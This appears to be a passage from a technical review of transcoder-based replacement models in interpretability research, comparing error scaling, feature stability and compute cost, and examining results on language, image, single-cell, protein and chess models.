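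$$\text{FVU} = c + a\,m^{-\alpha}$$

Their measurements can't rule this out. The table compares the pure law with a hypothetical one with a floor of 10% and an exponent of 0.24, chosen so that the two agree at both ends of the measured range.

| Features per layer | No floor | Floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 16,384 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 32,768 | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| 2.5 million | 13.5% | 16.0% |

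Within the range that Zhuo and colleagues tested, the two curves differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points. They separate beyond that range, where halving the FVU would take roughly 700 times as many features on the curve with a floor, compared with 76 times as many on the curve without one. Larger CLTs would show which curve is right, but Zhuo and colleagues say that the cost of training stopped them from going further.

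The exponents are reportedly of the same order as those that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* implies for TopK SAEs. However, the laws may not hold for other designs or measures. They also don't describe how size and sparsity interact, because each series varied one while holding the other at a single value.

### What the additional features are

The reported dictionary size is the number of features the researchers started with, many of which may never activate. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the live features, those that activated at least once on about 200,000 tokens, in transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With JumpReLU and an L0 of about 30, a dictionary of 524,000 features had 263,000 live ones, and a dictionary of a million had 262,000. A plot of error against nominal size could easily flatten at that point because the number of live features had stopped growing, and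 readers could mistake the plateau for a lower limit on error.

The training setup may explain many of the dead features. With the same activation function (TopK) and the same L0 of 64, one training program left 895,000 of a million features alive, while another left only 111,000. The suspected cause is the starting weights, which one program makes smaller as the dictionary gets wider. A sample of 200,000 tokens also misses rare but useful features, so some features counted as dead may not be.

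Features that do activate are not always reproducible. Using the program that kept most features alive, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then counted the features that appeared in both:

| Dictionary size | Live features | Recurring features | Recurring features' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
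| 65,000 | 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 131,000 | 130,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 262,000 | 259,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 895,000 | 22,000 | 13.7% |

The dictionary grew by a factor of 32, but the number of features that recurred across training runs only a little more than doubled. Most of the additional features seem to depend on chance differences between runs. They may still improve the fit, as a larger dictionary can, but an attribution graph that relies on them might look quite different if someone retrained the transcoder.

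This pattern applies to TopK. With a dictionary size of 262,000, JumpReLU transcoders produced about three times as many recurring features as TopK, so the share of features that reflects something stable in the model depends on the method as well as the dictionary size.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders at equal cost

A comparison of PLTs and CLTs with the same number of features is not a comparison at the same cost. With $L$ layers, $m$ features per layer and a residual stream of width $n$, ignoring small terms such as thresholds, the numbers of parameters are

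$$\text{PLTs: } 2Lmn, \qquad \text{CLT: } Lmn + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,mn$$

and the CLT has $(L+3)/4$ times as many. That is 5 times as many for the 17 layers of Anthropic's CLTs and nearly 10 times as many for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on this model has about 94 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the model it explains.

At equal feature counts, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs beat PLTs on reconstruction error, interpretability, next-token agreement and graph scores. Because some of that advantage could come from having more parameters, they also compared the two at fixed training compute, and found that CLTs did better on some metrics and about equally well on others. CLTs take more compute per feature but need far fewer features to reach the same performance. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently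 as PLTs, but add that PLTs can still give interesting results if a group finds them easier to train.

This agrees with the comparison on GPT-2 small at roughly equal parameter counts, where the CLTs' lead in replacement score was modest. So the large gap on Anthropic's telephone prompt, measured at equal feature counts, probably overstates how much someone with a fixed budget would gain by choosing a CLT.

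The number of PLT features that matches a CLT in training compute depends on how many tokens the PLTs train on. If PLTs train on the same tokens as a 10-million-feature CLT for a 17-layer network, they can have 50 million features with the same number of parameters. If training tokens increase in proportion to the number of features, compute rises with the square of the dictionary size, and the same compute is enough for only about 22 million.

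The software matters even more. A standard implementation multiplies by every decoder vector, whether or not its feature is active. Zhuo and colleagues use sparse decoding, which reads only the vectors of active features. By their operation counts, the decoder then accounts for less than 2% of the arithmetic in a training step. Nearly all the rest is the encoder, which is the same size in PLTs and CLTs. On 128 GPUs, the time per step fell from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, a smaller reduction than in arithmetic because memory access and communication between processors also take time. The CLT still needs memory for all its decoder weights.

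Ameisen and colleagues did not use sparse decoding, so repeating their compute comparison with sparse decoding should favour CLTs more. They estimate that, with their own method, training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor. Training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,800 hours.

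None of these comparisons shows which design is more faithful, because a CLT can achieve a better tradeoff between error and L0 partly through the kind of shortcut described in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

### Larger language models

Anthropic's results for two models suggest that larger models are harder to replace, but they can't isolate the effect of model size. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost twice the error of the CLT for the 18-layer model, despite having three times as many features, 2.7 times as many active ones and five times as many training tokens. The feature counts are totals across layers, and Anthropic has not published Haiku's number of layers. If Haiku had more than about 45 MLP layers, its CLT would have had fewer active features per layer than the smaller model's. The training text also differed, since Haiku's CLT had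 to reconstruct activations on fine-tuning data as well.

Families of models with matching transcoders allow a fairer test. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, with the same choice of dictionary sizes and target sparsity levels for each. Mwhanna's open Qwen3 transcoders also have the same dictionary size for each model, but their L0 varies more. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for models from both families:

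| Model | Layers | Features per layer | Features per MLP neuron | L0 at one late layer | Median replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 262,000 | 38 | 45 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 262,000 | 26 | 47 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 262,000 | 17 | 47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 262,000 | 12 | 41 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 164,000 | 13 | 44 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 164,000 | 9 | 56 | 0.40 |

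They measured L0 at a layer two thirds of the way through each model. These Gemma transcoders are labeled "small", which according to the announcement means an L0 of 10 to 20, so the label does not replace measuring L0 on the text in question.

The replacement score falls as the models get larger in both families. In the Gemma family, greater depth could explain this, because the replacement models are PLTs and each extra step on a path adds error. If every step lost the same share to errors in all four models, paths in the 27B model would need to be only about 50% longer than in the 1B model to account for the drop from 0.62 to 0.49. The 27B model has 138% more layers, so its individual MLPs may be no harder to imitate.

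Depth is a weaker explanation for Qwen3. For depth alone to explain the difference, by the same calculation, paths in the 14B model would have to be 28% longer than in the 8B model, but it has only 11% more layers. The 14B model's transcoders also had more active features at the layer where Shabalin and Piotrowski measured them, which should have helped. This suggests larger errors at each step, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. Their graphs for Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.60, which fits the trend, but used a different set of transcoders.

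The prompts also differ between models. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only short texts whose next token the model predicted correctly but without much confidence. A larger model is confident about more of the easy cases, so its remaining prompts may require more complicated computation. Using only prompts that pass the filter for every model would remove this difference.

The Gemma comparison also keeps dictionary size fixed, though it arguably should grow with the model. A 262,000-feature dictionary has 38 features for every MLP neuron in the 1B model but only 12 in the 27B model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that about 15,000 of the 193,000 live features at the tested layer each matched a single neuron in the 1B model, compared with 97,000 of 194,000 in the 27B model. The larger model's transcoder therefore had about half as many live features that did not match a single neuron. Matching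 the 1B model's ratio would take about 816,000 features per layer in the 27B model, or 51 million across all layers.

Whether larger models are harder to replace thus depends on what is held constant. The graph scores suggest that they are harder to replace when dictionary size is fixed and L0 is similar. There are no comparable measurements across model sizes for the uncorrected replacement model, where errors could build up further in deeper networks. The agent-memory study of Qwen3 models found near-perfect agreement, but the researchers probably added the errors back, so the result can't be relied on as evidence about the uncorrected model.

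## Full replacement in image, cell, protein and chess models

Researchers have also built sparse replacements for networks that generate or classify images, analyse cells and proteins, or play chess. Many of these networks have task-specific measures of success, such as whether a photograph gets the right label. The image generator runs the same network several times in a row, so errors can build up from run to run as well as from layer to layer.

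### An image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced MLPs in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model from Black Forest Labs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of several denoising steps (four here). FLUX.1[schnell] works on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder turns into pixels.

The first 19 blocks of the network have separate MLPs for the image and the prompt, and these two streams interact only through attention. The next 38 blocks process both together. Mazur and colleagues trained a PLT with 49,152 features for each of the two MLPs in the first 16 blocks. "Full replacement" here means replacing these 32 of the network's 76 MLPs.

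By the end of training, the FVU was 4–30% for the image MLPs and 0.1–1.1% for the text MLPs. The text figures may overstate the transcoders' accuracy, because the software pads every prompt to 512 tokens and most of the text data came from padding. Each transcoder also receives the current denoising step as an extra input, so it could be using information that the original MLP doesn't receive directly. Without this input, the FVU of the text transcoder at layer 6 rose from 0.9% to 1.7%.

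Mazur and colleagues then generated images for 512 prompts with all 32 transcoders in place at every step. Attention and normalisation ran as usual, and the researchers did not add the transcoders' errors back. Each step starts from the replacement's own earlier output, which makes this test harder than most language-model tests, which supply the true text at every position. The table compares the final latents with the original model's.

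| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.784 | 0.796 |
| Mean squared error | 0.479 | 0.431 |

If two latents have equal lengths, a cosine similarity of 0.784 means a squared error of about 43% of the squared length. That result is hard to judge without a baseline, such as a run with the 32 MLPs removed, or the similarity between two images that the original model generates from different prompts.

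In the ten pairs of images shown in the study, the replacement keeps the overall composition, the style, and the positions and rough outlines of objects. The differences are mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the two models generate qualitatively the same images, but they don't count how often an object went missing across the 512 prompts. They could have used the method from their intervention experiments, in which annotators labelled about 4,100 pairs of images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

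A separate check suggests that later denoising steps can strongly amplify a deviation. Mazur and colleagues used an error-corrected local replacement model, which differs from the original network only by rounding error, at one step and ran the original network at the others. The mean squared error of the final latent was 0.00008 with the replacement at the last step and 0.025 with it at the first, about 300 times as much. If rounding errors are equally large at every step, the three later steps multiplied the root-mean-square deviation by about 18. The much larger transcoder errors probably grow by a smaller factor, because the distance between two latents is limited. Using the uncorrected transcoders at one step at a time would show which steps contribute most to the final error.

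The early steps also determine much of what the image contains. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never did. The composition may survive replacement because the prompt has most of its influence early and the text transcoders are accurate. Fine detail probably depends more on the image stream, where the errors are larger.

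The attribution graphs show the same imbalance. On average, error nodes supplied 3.5% of the input to be explained for features in the text stream and 30% for features in the image stream, although the 30% includes features that the researchers left unexplored to save computation. In a perturbation test on 30 graphs, the predicted effects of removing features had a Spearman correlation of 0.66–0.69 with the measured effects in the original model, close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found for a language model.

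### Image classifiers

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* tests CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP's image network has 12 layers. It splits each image into patches and uses one token per patch, plus a summary token whose final vector represents the whole image. CLIP classifies an image by comparing this vector with the vectors for captions that each name one possible class.

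The study uses three image collections and three sparsity methods: JumpReLU, TopK, and a TopK variant that also keeps strongly negative activations. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity between reconstructed and true MLP outputs was 0.92–0.97. The variance explained ($R^2$) was mostly 0.89–0.95, with a low of 0.85.

The researchers then replaced more and more layers, working back from the end of the network, and let the errors build up. The results below are for TopK on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, using the CLIP version with larger patches (ViT-B/32). The original model's accuracy is 61.65%.

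| Layers replaced | Summary token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 61.39% | 61.20% |
| Last 5 | 61.86% | 62.08% |
| Last 9 | 61.69% | 54.84% |
| All 12 | 61.74% | 51.12% |

Replacing the MLPs for the summary token alone hardly changes the accuracy, even when it is done in all 12 layers. This is a weak test because the patches still go through the original MLPs, and attention passes their content to the summary token. Removing the summary token's MLP outputs would show how much the accuracy depends on them.

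With all tokens replaced, nearly all the damage comes from the first seven layers, even though the CLT reconstructed the eighth to tenth layers worst. It explained about 86% of the variance in those layers, compared with at least 96% in the first layer. The layer where an error occurs seems to matter more here than the error's size. An error in a patch at an early layer can spread through many rounds of attention, while one at the last layer can't reach the summary token.

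CLTs did slightly worse than PLTs under full replacement. PLTs reached 53.89% on CIFAR-100 and also led by 0.4 and 1.2 points on the other two datasets. CLTs may have done worse because early errors spread more directly in them, but the researchers didn't test this. In Anthropic's 18-layer language model, by contrast, CLTs did better than PLTs.

### A single-cell model

Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied a version of the language model Pythia-410M that predicts a cell's type from a list of its gene names, ordered mainly by how active the genes are. They trained a PLT with 8,192 features for every MLP, using 60 million tokens of heart cell data, and then replaced all the MLPs at once.

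| | Validation loss | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.48 | 0 |
| All MLPs replaced by transcoders | 4.63 | 2.41 |
| All MLPs removed | 12.67 | 10.52 |

A loss on lists of genes has no familiar scale, so removing the MLPs (zero ablation) gives a useful baseline. The high loss in the third row shows that attention alone does much worse. Relative to this baseline, the transcoders recover 79% of the loss.

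The baseline is also very easy to beat. The model without MLPs has a higher loss than one that gives every token in Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability, which would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. Mean ablation would probably be a stricter comparison.

A rise of 2.15 nats is large in absolute terms, because it means that the true token typically gets less than an eighth of its original probability. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced every MLP in GPT-2 small, the true token kept about half of its original probability.

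Hosokawa and colleagues do not report how often the replacement model predicts the right cell type, which is the model's task. Most tokens in a prompt spell out gene names, so the average loss may be a poor measure of cell-type accuracy. They traced a circuit for one artery-lining cell and found features for three genes closely associated with such cells, which makes the circuit biologically plausible but not necessarily faithful to the original model.

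### Protein and chess models

In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) present ProtoMech, a CLT for the six-layer protein model ESM2-8M. The CLT has 3,200 features per layer and a total L0 of 96. They trained small classifiers on the original model's last MLP output, then ran them on the CLT's reconstruction of that output.

| Task | Original | CLT | PLTs |
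|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising protein families (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations (Spearman correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The F1 score combines the share of family members that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Tsui and colleagues describe the CLT's results as recovering 89% and 82% of the original performance. However, with four unrelated proteins for every family member, a classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.33, which is a more natural baseline than zero. Relative to that baseline, the CLT recovers 83% of the original performance and the PLTs 28%.

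These results also come from a partial replacement, in which MLP errors carry forward from layer to layer but every attention output comes from the original model. When Tsui and colleagues recomputed attention as well, performance fell considerably, even with only six layers.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which studies the chess network Leela Chess Zero, goes further by also training sparse substitutes for attention. Each substitute consists of many small attention heads that each write one direction, with only 30 active per square. The variance explained is above 0.6 throughout, but it is lower for attention in the middle layers than elsewhere.

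These scores describe one module at a time, so they don't show how well the network would play with all 30 modules replaced. The study's causal evidence comes from interventions that change individual features while the original network runs. In one position, three attention features carried information about a bishop's control of a square next to the enemy king. Blocking that information lowered the probability of the checkmating move from 28.8% to 23.4%.

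### Layer-level fit and task performance

The CLIP study allows the best comparison between the two, because it reports both for many CLTs. These are its results on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, with every MLP replaced for all tokens:

| CLIP version | Sparsity method | Variance explained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller patches | JumpReLU | 95.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
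| Smaller patches | TopK | 94.5% | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| Smaller patches | TopK with negative values | 90.8% | 84.3% | 70.8% |
| Larger patches | TopK | 90.0% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| Larger patches | JumpReLU | 89.8% | 80.4% | 71.6% |
| Larger patches | TopK with negative values | 85.0% | 80.4% | 60.3% |

Replacement models that fit better generally lose less accuracy, and small differences in fit can have a large effect. Explaining 91% of the variance instead of 95% lowers accuracy by more than 12 points. But models with the same fit can lose different amounts of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with smaller patches, the JumpReLU and TopK CLTs both explained 93.7% of the variance, yet accuracy fell by 3.5 points with JumpReLU and 7.2 with TopK.

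Like top-1 agreement, classification accuracy can miss large changes. In another experiment on the larger-patch version, the researchers replaced only the last MLP, then removed the contribution of whichever layer's features mattered most to the reconstruction. On the image collection COCO, this raised the KL divergence from 0.010 to 0.162, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. On ImageNet-100, a similar intervention raised the KL divergence to 0.232 and lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

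A replacement can score higher than the original, as the CLIP model did with its last five layers replaced. Tsui and colleagues report something similar for protein families on which ESM2 had an F1 score below 0.5. ESM2 averaged 0.39 on these families, while small circuits taken from the CLT averaged 0.43. The team suggests that the sparse features filter out noise. Selection could also explain the gain, because any imperfect copy will tend to look better on cases chosen for the original's low scores. Either way, a higher score means the replacement behaves differently from the original, so it shouldn't count as better fidelity. Measuring how often the two models give the same answer, including the same wrong answer, would avoid this problem.

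For image generators, comparing the images by eye may be too lenient, since two images can share a composition but differ in every detail. Latent similarity may be too strict, because it also penalises differences no viewer would care about, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

Chess puzzles have an unusually good range of difficulty for testing a replacement model. Without searching ahead, the original network solves 99.6% of puzzles that require checkmate in one move and 70.7% of those that require it in five. A replacement might solve the easy puzzles despite substantial errors, so comparing the two networks' moves on the harder ones would be a better test.
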